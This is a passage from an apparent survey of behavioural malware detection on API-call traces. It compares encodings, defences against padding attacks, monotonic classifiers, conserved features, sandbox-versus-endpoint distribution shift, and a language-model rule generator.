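In self-attention, the network computes a list of numbers, v_j, from each call j and describes each call i by a weighted average of these lists. The weight a_ij sets how much call j contributes to the description of call i, and the weights for each i add up to 1. If a file read has a weight of 0.7 in the description of a later network connection, that description mostly reflects the read. The network also needs each call's position, because an average ignores order. Distance no longer weakens the link between two calls, but a sequence of 1,024 calls requires about a million comparisons.

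Convolutional networks (CNNs) are simpler. Like the early monitors, they work on short windows of calls, but they learn during training which patterns matter instead of storing the windows.

### What the arguments add

Most early networks received only the names of the calls, without their arguments, like the monitors of the 1990s. Zhang, Qi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Malware Analysis with Feature Engineering and Feature Learning*, added the arguments. Their detector represents each call by 102 numbers: 8 for the name, 4 for its category and 90 for the arguments. It encodes whole numbers together with the argument's name, since 22 means one thing as a network port and another as a size. It breaks file paths into nested folders, so that two files in the same folder get partly similar values. CNNs then process two or three calls at a time, and a bidirectional LSTM combines the results.

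*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) describes another recurrent detector, which leaves out the arguments and splits each call into a category, an action and an object. For RegCreateKeyExW, which creates an entry in the Windows registry, the category is "registry", the action is "create" and the object is "RegKeyEx". Even if this call is rare in the training data, the network can still apply what it has learned from other calls that create something or involve the registry.

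Recording a call's arguments adds a new measurement, which can separate programs that make the same calls in the same order. Splitting the call's name into category, action and object may make learning easier, but it cannot reduce the Bayes error. All three parts follow from the name, so two programs with identical sequences of names will still look identical.

In *Nebula*, Trizna, Biggio and colleagues (2023) widened the input further, training a transformer on call names, arguments and return codes together with file, network and registry activity. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the transformer improved on earlier networks by up to 12% on one data set. But several of those networks had received only API calls, so the comparison changed the input as well as the model.

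In one set of traces, only about 400 of more than 6,000 file paths occurred more than once, so Trizna and colleagues replaced user names, file hashes and internet addresses with general placeholders. This preprocessing helps a network generalise, but two programs that contact different public addresses may then look alike. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) warn that aggressive preprocessing can give different behaviours similar features, and that benign and malicious programs may behave similarly anyway, for different purposes.

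### The same traces in different forms

Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, separated the effect of the model from that of the encoding. They trained three kinds of network to sort programs into benign software and six types of malware, using up to 1,024 calls from each program. They compared an encoding that kept names, text, whole numbers and memory addresses in separate fields with one that treated the whole report as a string of words.

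The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the seven classes. For each class, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of samples assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's samples that the detector finds.

| Network | Separate fields | String of words |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| LSTM | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Transformer | 97.0% | 85.8% |

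Changing the encoding made a difference of 9 to 11 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for changing the network. The transformer, the newest of the three designs, did worst with both encodings. Qu and colleagues suggest that the useful patterns in API calls are mostly local, which suits a CNN.

The training data mattered too. Before the group added more keyloggers (programs that record what a user types), the CNN trained on words recognised almost none of them, and the gap in F1 between the encodings was about 22 points. F1 gives each class equal weight, so failure on one rare class lowers it sharply. In overall accuracy, the encodings were only four to six points apart, even with the extra samples.

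Including the API calls' arguments helped only in the encoding with separate fields. When everything was encoded as a string of words, the network did best with the call names alone, possibly because it could not distinguish names from arguments. The networks also gave considerable weight to memory addresses, which are fragile features because they change from one run to the next.

*Malware Detection based on API Calls* reports a similar result with the classifier kept fixed. A random forest recognised benign programs with an F1 score of 0.87 from counts of single calls, but only 0.71 from counts of three-call runs. It wrongly flagged about 17% of benign programs with single-call counts and 43% with three-call counts. The counts of three-call runs almost completely determine the counts of single calls, so the forest did worse with more information.

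Both studies show that the encoding can matter more than the model, even when it adds no information. A classifier that works on re-encoded traces, combined with the encoding step, is itself a classifier that works on the original traces. So if re-encoding improves the result, the original traces already contained enough information to achieve it, and the earlier classifier had failed to learn it. In the Flash study's terms, such a gain reduces the learning vulnerability but does not show whether the original record was vulnerable, and neither study tested an attack.

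### What a high evasion rate leaves open

Digregorio and colleagues evaded both of the recurrent detectors described above in up to 99% of tests, including tests in which they reran the altered programs. They also found that an older attack needed many more changes to evade these newer models, so the upgrades had made evasion harder, at least until a more efficient attack appeared.

An evasion rate near 100% does not by itself show feature vulnerability, because the altered sequences may lie in a blind spot. For instance, they may contain combinations of calls that no ordinary program makes, in which case retraining could remove the error.

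As with the mimicry ransomware, researchers can test whether the features are good enough by retraining the network on altered sequences, then measuring its detection rate on new altered sequences and its false-positive rate. Suppose the network flagged 1% of benign programs before retraining. If the retrained network detects 95% of the new samples and still flags only 1% of benign programs, the features were good enough. If it can reach 95% only by flagging half of all benign programs, this network cannot reliably distinguish the altered malware from benign programs.

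### Defences for a recurrent network

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, an early comparison of defences, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM on API calls from a collection of 500,000 programs, half of them malicious. Attacks that added calls to the traces evaded the undefended network almost every time. The group then tested several defences against an attacker who did not know the network's parameters, one who did, and one who had also adapted the attack to the defence.

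| Defence | What changed | Detected, network unknown | Detected, network known | Detected, attack adapted to the defence | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 0% | Not applicable | 0.89% |
| Merging similar calls | Encoding | 49% | 87% | 39% | 0.99% |
| Vote among nine networks | Classifier | 73% | 48% | 20% | 0.81% |
| Vote among nine networks that read different stretches | Classifier and input | 57% | 86% | 23% | 0.84% |
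| Adversarial training | Training data | 12% | 48% | 11% | 0.91% |

Merging similar calls, which treats different versions of the same function as one call, roughly halved the number of distinct calls. The detector scores the trace before and after merging and raises an alarm if the scores differ greatly. When calls were merged more aggressively, unrelated ones were grouped together and accuracy fell by 7%, an example of the problem that Ponte and colleagues describe.

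The nine networks that voted together used the same features and training data as the single LSTM. Voting raised detection from almost nothing to 48% or 73%, depending on what the attacker knew, and slightly reduced false alarms. A better classifier therefore removed a substantial part of the error, though much less when the attacker adapted to the defence.

Adversarial training did poorly, but it was a single round with 14,000 altered samples. Even its lowest detection rate, 11%, was about twelve times the false-positive rate, so the call names still differed somewhat between malware and benign programs, as the features did in the Flash study. The experiment doesn't show how much of that difference a better training procedure could have used.

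All the defences became much less effective once the attacker took them into account. Merging calls held up best, but the detector still missed 61% of the malware. The results come from a 2019 network that received only call names, so they provide little evidence about detectors that also record arguments.

### Retraining until a new attack fails

*How to Train your Antivirus* describes a more thorough retraining experiment on a component of a commercial antivirus product. The network processed a whole sandbox report, including files, registry keys, commands and the names of API functions, rather than a call sequence. An automated attacker could add entries to a report or replace some, but could not remove any. The experiment allowed only changes that a working program could make, but it applied them to the reports and confirmed only a handful on running programs.

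After each of 15 rounds of attack, the researchers retrained the network on the altered reports. They then trained a new attacker from scratch to search for remaining weaknesses.

| Network | Attacks that succeeded, stricter limit on changes | Attacks that succeeded, looser limit | Accuracy on ordinary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Retrained on unrestricted numerical changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
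| Retrained on feasible changes | 0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The network type and features stayed the same, so nearly all of the original failure was a learning vulnerability. Training on numerical changes that may not correspond to any real program barely helped. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found the same with static malware features.

Before retraining, the network relied heavily on file names, which malware can easily change. Retraining made it give more weight to registry keys, commands and API functions. The attacker could add API functions but not replace them, so the original ones always stayed in the report, and the information needed to resist this attack was there even before retraining.

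This is strong evidence that retraining can work on behavioural data, but only against the changes the attacker was allowed to make. The test did not cover malware that omitted or split up some of its usual actions. The study reports an overall accuracy of 99.1% but no separate false-positive rate. A large rise in false alarms is unlikely at that accuracy unless benign programs were a small part of the test.

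### Discarding unrelated calls

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, tried to recover the meaningful parts of a sequence after an attacker had padded it with harmless-looking calls. Their detector uses critical behaviour units, which are short groups of calls that together perform a task and help distinguish malware from benign software. For example, the calls "open, read, close" together read a file.

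The detector learns these units from unaltered traces. In a new trace, it searches for each unit's calls in the right order, even if other calls come between them, and discards any call that belongs to no unit. One part of a transformer then represents each unit, and another part processes the sequence of units.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on API calls from Android apps. They also gave the filtered sequences to four older kinds of network, so the filter's effect can be separated from the model's. The table gives results for the heaviest of eight levels of padding.

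| Network | Malicious sequences detected, unfiltered | Alarms that were genuine, unfiltered | Malicious sequences detected, filtered | Alarms that were genuine, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.7% | 99.0% | 81.3% | 93.6% |
| CNN | 63.3% | 99.4% | 74.4% | 93.7% |
| Transformer | 70.2% | 99.2% | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| Autoencoder | 72.4% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 82.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues' model | Not tested | Not tested | 90.2% | 94.4% |

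The effect of the classifier is easiest to judge in the unfiltered columns, where replacing the LSTM with a transformer raised detection by almost ten points without making the alarms less reliable. With filtered input, the group's own model improved on the ordinary transformer by another five points.

Filtering had a larger effect on detection, but part of the gain may come from the models raising alarms more readily. Judging from the table, the LSTM, the CNN and the transformer each raised roughly ten times as many false alarms after filtering. A comparison at a fixed false-positive rate would have shown how much of the improvement was real. The autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct sequences, improved on both measures.

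The group also tried adversarial training, which detected 77.1% of the padded sequences, and 94.7% of its alarms were genuine. They attribute the weak result to the altered samples' close resemblance to normal ones. That would suggest feature vulnerability, but their own model detected 90.2% with nearly the same share of genuine alarms. Since the filter only removes calls, the unfiltered sequences must have contained enough information to do equally well.

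A much simpler method, which counted the critical behaviours and passed the counts to a basic neural network, performed nearly as well as the full model. It detected 89.5% of the padded sequences, and 92.7% of its alarms were correct. Choosing which calls to consider seems to have mattered more here than how sophisticated the network was.

The filter also worked on Linux system calls, where Zhan and colleagues' detector again had the highest scores. However, they did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it, and such knowledge had greatly weakened every defence in the 2019 comparison. Another way to limit the effect of padding is to use a classifier whose score cannot fall when behaviour is added, which researchers have also tried on Windows API data.

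The detector performed worse against ordinary change in apps over time than against padding. When Zhan and colleagues trained it on apps from 2013, its F1 score averaged 0.72 on apps from the following four years, compared with 0.92 under the heaviest padding. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in the test over time the detector classified whole apps, flagging an app if any of its sequences looked malicious.

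### Tables and graphs

A graph can preserve relationships that a table of counts loses. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning*, Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues compared the two on the same Windows programs. Each node in their graphs is an API function that a process called, and links connect functions that ran consecutively or shared data. A graph neural network classified the graphs, while a set of decision trees classified tables of file, registry and process activity.

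The trees trained on tables were slightly more accurate than the graph network on files from the same sources as the training data, at 99.5% against 98.9%. On files from other sources, the trees detected only 41% of the malware and the graph network 31%. Packing the programs lowered detection to about 86% for both, and only 76% of the graph network's alarms were then correct, compared with 99.5% for the trees. Using a richer record and a deeper network therefore doesn't always produce a better detector. Because the comparison changed both the model and the representation, it can't show which caused the difference.

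Bettaieb and colleagues tested deliberate evasion only on static features. Their attack evaded the table-based detector about 99% of the time and the graph-based one almost never, but they had designed it against the table-based detector. The graph-based detector's apparent resistance may therefore disappear under an attack designed against it.

Their retraining results are more informative because the features and the type of classifier stayed the same. After retraining, the table-based detector recognised 99.9% of altered malware from the same source as its training data but only 10.6% of altered malware from elsewhere. Its accuracy on ordinary files from other sources fell from 76% to 53%, little better than guessing, since half the files were malicious. Whether retraining appeared to solve the problem depended on the source of the test malware.

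## Classifiers whose score added behaviour cannot lower

Padding works because an ordinary classifier treats some activity as a sign that a program is benign. For example, if most programs that show dialog boxes are harmless, the classifier learns to lower a program's score for showing one, and malware can show a few to lower its own score. Retraining and filtering both depend on recognising such additions. Developers can also choose a classifier whose score never falls when a program does more.

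Such a classifier is monotonic. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature of x exceeds the same feature of x′. A classifier with score f is monotonic if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). The proof that padding cannot help takes two lines:

1. If a detector with threshold t flags malware with feature vector x, then f(x) ≥ t, and added activity can only turn x into some x′ with x ≤ x′.
2. Therefore f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, and the detector still flags the malware.

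The proof holds however much activity the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. But it requires features that extra activity cannot lower. A count of files written meets this requirement, but average write entropy does not, because the attacker can lower it by writing additional, less random data.

The simplest monotonic classifier is a weighted sum with no negative weights. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies a monotonic classifier to execution logs, so a new line in a log can never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious. This suits a detector on a user's computer, because the score that triggers an alarm early in a run cannot fall as the log grows.

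If an attacker can reach every larger feature vector, no classifier can do better against that attacker than the best monotonic classifier on the same features. For any classifier g, we can build a classifier h that flags a vector exactly when g flags that vector and every larger one. Then h is monotonic, and it raises no more false alarms than g because it flags only vectors that g also flags. It also catches all the malware that g would catch no matter what behaviour the attacker added.

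### An example with two counts

Suppose a detector counts the files a program overwrites and the dialog boxes it shows. A piece of malware has the vector (5, 0), and a photo editor has (2, 3). An ordinary classifier might subtract the second count from the first and flag any program that scores at least 4. It flags the malware, which scores 5, but not the editor, which scores −1. If the malware also shows two dialog boxes, its score falls to 3 and the classifier no longer flags it.

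A monotonic classifier could use only the first count and keep the threshold at 4. It would flag the malware and pass the editor. Adding dialog boxes to the malware would not change its classification, because added behaviour cannot lower the first count.

Monotonic classifiers have difficulty with some benign programs, such as a batch photo converter that overwrites six files and shows three dialog boxes. Because (5, 0) ≤ (6, 3), every monotonic classifier that flags the malware must also flag the converter. The ordinary classifier gives the converter a score of 3 and passes it, so it does better here as long as nobody tries to evade it. An attacker can remove that advantage by having the malware overwrite one more file and show three dialog boxes. The malware then has the same vector as the converter, so no classifier can separate the two.

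The protection also fails if the malware splits its work across processes. Suppose five processes each overwrite one file, and the detector judges each process separately. Each process then has the vector (1, 0), which is smaller than the editor's (2, 3), so a monotonic classifier cannot flag any of them without also flagging the editor. The proof does not cover this case, because the counts have gone down. Cooperating ransomware processes exploited the same weakness in ShieldFS and RWGuard. A detector that added up the five processes' counts would get (5, 0) again.

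### The cost in ordinary detection

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) measured how much ordinary detection a monotonic classifier loses. The study used scans of 1.1 million Windows programs from 2011 to 2014, with features taken from the program files and from the programs' behaviour in a sandbox, such as the files they opened and the processes they started.

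The group first considered how easily an attacker could raise or lower each feature, and kept 8 of 13 categories. It dropped network addresses because attackers can change them freely, and runs of consecutive API calls because inserting an extra call breaks up a run. It also redefined some features. An attacker can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a file but would find it hard to obtain one, so the group set that feature to 1 when the signature was missing.

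To imitate real use, the researchers trained on 500,000 scans from before a given date and tested on the next 40,000, and repeated this for five dates. The monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of the malware on average, at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. The group calls the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. However, the ordinary classifier had about twice as many features, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the monotonic constraint from that of the missing features.

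Raising the alarm when either classifier detected malware recovered most of the loss. One such pair detected 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, which added behaviour could not hide. The other 17% depended on the ordinary classifier, so added behaviour might still have hidden it.

Incer and colleagues did not test evasive malware, because the proof already covers added behaviour. It is unclear whether attackers can lower the values of the features that the group kept. The group expected that removing a file access would usually disrupt the malware. This is convincing for the number of files that ransomware overwrites, but less so for features that record access to a file with a particular name, since a malware author may be able to choose another name.

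In late 2018, Microsoft added monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus service. They detected less malware overall than the ordinary classifiers, so the company used both. Microsoft reported that each month, on about 200,000 devices, one monotonic classifier blocked malware that the other classifiers missed, but it gave no false-positive rate. The monotonic classifiers ignored digital signatures because some malware carried valid ones that attackers had obtained by impersonating legitimate businesses.

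### Padded malware on Windows

In the doctoral thesis *Detecting Mimicry Attacks in Windows Malware* (University of California, Los Angeles), Yin (2023) found a way to keep some information about the order of API calls. Yin's detector groups calls that involve related resources, such as the same file, and records whether one call in the group came at any point before another. If a program opens a file and later writes to it, the feature for "open before write" is 1, and it stays at 1 however many calls come in between.

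The thesis used traces from 21,274 programs, about half of them malicious. Yin ranked the features by how much more common they were in benign programs than in malware, then either made roughly the top half monotonic or removed it. An ordinary classifier ran alongside the constrained one, and the detector flagged a program if either classifier did. Yin also tried pairs of consecutive calls as simpler features, with the same type of classifier.

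The table gives the share of malware detected. The padded malware consisted of working programs that Yin modified to make extra harmless calls. For the merged traces, Yin inserted recorded malicious calls into benign recordings, which mixes the two more thoroughly than a working program could.

| Features | Classifier | Ordinary malware | Padded malware | Merged traces | False-positive rate on ordinary data |
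|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of calls | Ordinary | 98.7% | 42.2% | 22.7% | 0.5% |
| Pairs of calls | With monotonic constraints | 99.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 1.7% |
| Pairs of calls | With features removed | 99.1% | 84.9% | 72.3% | 1.4% |
| Grouped calls | Ordinary | 98.6% | 72.5% | 38.6% | 0.7% |
| Grouped calls | With monotonic constraints | 99.0% | 96.0% | 83.2% | 1.7% |
| Grouped calls | With features removed | 99.0% | 95.8% | 83.5% | 1.9% |

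Monotonic constraints provide some of the best evidence that changing the classifier can help. With pairs of calls as features, adding the constraints raised detection of padded malware by 46 percentage points. The pairs therefore contained enough information to detect most of the padded malware, but the ordinary classifier did not use it. Switching from pairs to grouped calls without the constraints raised detection by 30 points, and combining the two changes worked best.

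Part of the gain may come from raising alarms more often, since the constrained detectors had two to four times as many false positives as the ordinary classifiers. Yin did not report what the ordinary classifiers would have detected at that higher false-positive rate. Yin also chose the number of constrained features using results on these same attacks, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

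Removing the benign features worked about as well as constraining them. Like Zhan and colleagues' filter, removal adds no information, so the improvement must come from stopping harmless activity from outweighing the rest. Removal is riskier, though, because detection collapsed when Yin removed too many features, whereas too many monotonic constraints reduced it only slightly.

The two-line proof does not cover the whole detector because about half of the features remained unconstrained. Yin tested this weakness with an automated search that had full access to the classifier under attack but could only add features. The detector with grouped calls and monotonic constraints caught 33% of the resulting vectors, compared with 12.5% for an ordinary classifier. Partial constraints therefore do not guarantee protection even against additions. A separately trained detector of the same design caught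 97.5% of the same vectors, so an attacker without access to the detector would have found it much harder to evade.

Constraining every feature would restore the guarantee, but in Yin's tests this lowered detection to about 89% and raised the false-positive rate to 5–8%, which Yin considers too high for a good detector.

### Features that malware cannot lose

Monotonic classifiers protect against additions, but an attacker may also be able to remove or replace features. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for features that malware has to keep. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone stops the malware from working.

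They studied malicious PDF files, using detectors that examine a file's contents or structure without opening it. To find the conserved features, they deleted parts of each malicious file one at a time and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they tried replacing the part with a harmless one from another file. A feature counted as conserved for that file only if both changes stopped the malicious behaviour. Because files differed, they then discarded any feature if the number of files that could do without it was at least three times the number that needed it.

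Very few features were conserved. The structural detector SL2013 had 8 out of 6,087, and its successor Hidost had 7 out of 961. Most concerned embedded scripts or actions that a PDF file performs when someone opens it.

Ordinary feature selection would have missed most of these. When Tong and colleagues had a classifier choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Some features distinguish malware well only because attackers have been careless. For instance, whether a PDF names an author may be informative, but an attacker can easily add a name.

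The group used the conserved features to make adversarial training more realistic. It retrained the detectors on altered feature vectors but left the conserved features unchanged. It then tested the detectors against an automated search that could add, delete and exchange parts of real PDF files. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files failed to evade each version.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
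|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 2 |
| Retrained on altered vectors | 62 | 70 |
| Retrained on altered vectors with conserved features fixed | 87 | 100 |
| Retrained on altered files | 96 | 98 |

The detectors kept the same features and type of classifier, so most of the original failure was a learning vulnerability. Holding seven or eight features constant also made the altered vectors much more useful for training.

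Retraining on altered files protected mainly against the search that had produced those files, although its results in the table look just as good. A different attack, which only added features, evaded most of the detectors retrained this way every time, but it never evaded the versions retrained with conserved features fixed.

But a detector cannot rely on conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features withstood the automated search completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of 4%. Features that malware needs may also be common in benign files.

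Malware may also hide a conserved part from the detector without removing it. One attack exploited a flaw in how a third detector read PDF files, and the version of that detector that used only conserved features caught none of the files. The version retrained on all its features, with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%. Splitting ransomware's work among processes has a similar effect, so whether a feature is conserved depends on the unit of analysis as well as the malware.

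Applying the idea to API traces is harder. Yin points out that malicious sequences vary in length and that other calls may interrupt them, so it is less clear which features an attack needs.

Earlier work had tried to limit the damage from changed features without finding out which ones malware needed. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, modified Drebin, an Android detector that checks apps for features such as permissions, API calls and network addresses without running them. Drebin adds up a weight for each feature it finds. An attacker can bring a score of 4 to zero by changing one feature if that feature has a weight of 4, but has to change eight if each has a weight of 0.5. The group therefore trained Drebin to spread its weight over more features. This made evasion harder and only slightly reduced ordinary detection, but it did not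 rule out any type of change, so an attacker who could make enough changes would still succeed.

### Training against a different kind of change

Adversarial training offers no guarantee comparable to the monotonic proof, because its effect depends on the training examples. Yin retrained the ordinary grouped-call classifier on benign traces with one short malicious sequence inserted. The retrained classifier caught 71% of the padded malware, about the same as before. When the training samples instead contained many kinds of malicious behaviour, the classifier caught 99.8% of the traces with the short sequence.

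In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared two kinds of adversarial training on a detector that its developers update every month to keep up with changes in malware. The updates combine many older labelled samples with a few hundred recent ones. The detector uses static features, converting each Windows file into an image that a neural network classifies.

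One attack made small changes to the values throughout the image and had full access to the network. The other modified working malware files and had access only to the detector's score. The table gives averages over five monthly updates and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Adversarial training | Attacks on feature values that succeeded | Attacks with real files that succeeded | Ordinary malware detected |
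|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| On altered feature values | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| On altered recent files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| On altered recent and older files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on altered feature values almost eliminated attacks of that kind but did nothing against attacks that modified real files. Other versions of this training gave figures of 10.2% to 15.0% for real files, but results varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little. Training on altered recent files cut the success of the real-file attack by more than half with almost no loss of ordinary detection, but gave no protection against changes to feature values. Li and colleagues explain this by the shape of the changes, since the attack on feature values altered the whole image slightly, while modifying a working file affected only a few places.

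The protection was limited even within one kind of attack. When the changes to feature values were four times as large as those in training, the attack's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training with the larger changes reduced that rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of ordinary malware.

Li and colleagues suggest running detectors trained against different attacks side by side and raising an alarm if any one of them detects malware. The combined detectors of Incer and colleagues and of Yin already worked this way, though with more false alarms. An attacker would have to evade every detector at once, but the combination would still stop only attacks that at least one detector could resist.

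### When a different classifier is enough

A monotonic classifier can resist added behaviour without training on examples of it, provided its features are suitable. In the two-count example, it works if the malware has to overwrite five files, the detector counts all five overwrites in one feature vector, and few benign programs overwrite as many. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can do the same damage with fewer overwrites, or divide them among processes that the detector judges separately. If many benign programs overwrite five or more files, the guarantee still holds, but false alarms make the detector unusable.

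Retraining an ordinary classifier can sometimes work where a monotonic one would raise too many false alarms, because the retrained classifier can use any difference between evasive malware and benign programs, including signs of padding. This works only until attackers find a change that removes the difference. Both remedies also require the malicious activity to affect the features. As Yin notes, when a trace does not reflect what makes a program malicious, no method that relies on the trace can classify the program correctly.

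## Detection on users' computers and with language models

A classifier can misjudge a trace even when nobody has tried to evade detection. Kaya and colleagues measured how far detection falls when a detector trained on sandbox traces classifies endpoint traces.

The researchers obtained about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 26,000 programs, roughly 900 of them malicious, that the company's earlier checks had left unresolved. For comparison, the researchers gathered traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They kept only the kinds of action that all three sources recorded, such as creating files, registry keys and processes, so that the classifiers received the same kinds of feature from each. They trained the classifiers on programs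 first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

| Training traces | Test traces | Training method | Malware detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | Standard | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | Standard | About 17% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | Standard | About 49% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | Improved | About 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | Improved | About 52% |

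These figures are for the simplest of three neural networks, which counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace. The other two, one based on Nebula, process the trace as a sequence. With endpoint training, they detected only about 43% of the malware, so a more sophisticated classifier did not help here.

The endpoint figures are probably a little optimistic. The group had too little endpoint malware for a separate validation set, so it chose the best versions of each network by their results on the test data. When it instead chose sandbox-trained versions by their results on sandbox traces, the simplest network detected between 7.5% and 14.2% of endpoint malware.

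### Harder programs and more varied behaviour

Part of the fall from 95% occurs because the behavioural detector comes last in the chain, after the easy cases have been removed. To measure this effect separately, Kaya and colleagues kept the sandbox traces but changed the test's mix of malware families to match the endpoint data. Detection dropped from 93% to 63%. Antivirus products could not assign 24% of the endpoint malware to any known family, compared with 5% of the sandbox malware.

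The benign programs were also harder to classify. Nearly 8% of those in the endpoint test came from Microsoft, and almost all of these were updates for its Defender antivirus software. Such updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the endpoint-trained network gave them scores about two and a half times the benign average. Discarding samples on which antivirus engines disagreed, as many earlier studies had done, would have raised detection from 49.5% to 66.9%, but a detector in use has to classify those samples too.

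Programs also behave differently on different computers. The group compared traces with a measure that is near 0 for almost identical traces and near 1 for unrelated ones. Traces of the WannaCry ransomware differed by 0.16 on average within one sandbox, by 0.44 between endpoints, and by 0.67 between that sandbox and the endpoints. Benign software can vary even more. The launcher for the game platform Roblox downloads pictures and sounds or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. It never started a game in either sandbox, so a classifier trained on sandbox traces had no example of that behaviour.

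A classifier trained on sandbox data can also learn to rely on misleading features, which separate malware from benign programs in the training data but not elsewhere. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such features. In one sandbox, 3% of the programs interacted with the music player Spotify, and all were malicious. The operator had probably installed Spotify to make the sandbox look realistic, and malware that attaches itself to other programs then targeted it. On endpoints, the few programs that interacted with Spotify were all benign.

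Trace length was another misleading feature. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early, so very short sandbox traces usually come from malware, and the network learned to give them high scores. About a fifth of endpoint traces contained fewer than ten actions, but these were no more likely than longer ones to come from malware.

### The gain from better data

Training on endpoint traces raised detection by 32 percentage points, while the improved training methods added about five points to the sandbox-trained network and two or three to the endpoint-trained one. Endpoint data produced the larger gain even though the endpoint training set contained only about 500 malicious programs, compared with more than 46,000 in the larger sandbox set.

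The improved methods addressed the causes one at a time. For sandbox training, the group matched the mix of malware families to that on endpoints, which required some knowledge of endpoint data and raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. For endpoint training, it replaced the labels "malicious" and "benign" with intermediate values when antivirus engines disagreed, which added about one point. In both cases, training the network to represent two traces of the same program similarly added another one or two points.

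More detail did not always improve detection. The group restored kinds of action that it had removed from the sandbox traces and let the network use more of the names in them. Detection then rose from 95.0% to 97.8% in the same sandbox but fell from 60.7% to 53.4% in the other, because the extra detail was partly specific to the sandbox that recorded it.

The drop on endpoints is an example of distribution shift, in which the data a classifier is used on differ from its training data. Some of the malware hid from sandboxes, but nobody had altered it to get past these networks. Kaya and colleagues left such attacks out of their study, though they expect the networks to be vulnerable to them. The 17% figure therefore shows how low detection can be even when no attacker has tried to evade the classifier, but it doesn't measure feature vulnerability.

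Because the types of feature and classifier stayed the same, the training data must explain much of the failure. The endpoint-trained network still missed about half of the malware, and the reason for this is less clear. In a separate experiment, its detection rate was 35% with a quarter of the endpoint training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. More data would therefore probably help, but Kaya and colleagues doubt that it would raise detection to the sandbox level. Some malicious and benign programs may also have left nearly the same trace, but the group did not measure this overlap.

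The endpoint data come from one company's customers in 2018, so the exact rates may have changed, but sandboxes still differ from ordinary computers. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) found features of real computers that were missing from all seven sandboxes it tested.

### Rules written by a language model

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply general knowledge to sandbox reports. For example, a person who knows what Spotify is would not treat it as a sign of malware.

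They first asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify 1,000 programs directly from their reports. It recognised 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, far too many for practical use. In one case it labelled a harmless program malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, although 158 of 7,006 benign programs in the training data did the same.

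The group therefore had the model write rules that software could check automatically. For each of 4,307 known malware samples, the model picked out behaviours that seemed to distinguish the sample from benign software and wrote a rule to detect each one, producing 13,998 rules in total. The group kept the 8,648 rules that ran properly, matched the sample they were written for and flagged none of the 7,006 benign programs. It then sorted these into about 2,400 sets so that versions of the same rule would count only once.

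A program that matches no rule counts as benign, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malware. The language model classifies the cases in between. The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, the language model and a set of decision trees that uses static features of the file.

Saul and colleagues built the rules and trained the other detectors on data up to September 2019, then tested them on the following twelve months. The table gives averages over that year.

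| Detector | Information used | Malware detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Sandbox report | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with the language model for doubtful cases | Sandbox report | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Neurlux, an earlier neural network | Sandbox report | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Decision trees | File | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained every month | File | 95.8% | 0.08% |
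| Trident | Both | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The averages do not show how performance changed over the year. For eight months, the decision trees had F1 scores one or two points higher than the rules with the language model. The trees' F1 score then fell from 0.975 to 0.91 by the end of the year, while Trident's ended where it had started. The trees missed less than 5% of malware from familiar families in each of the first nine months but about 15% in the last two. The rules with the language model missed between 3% and 7% throughout the year. They also missed less malware from new families than the trees did in eleven of the twelve months.

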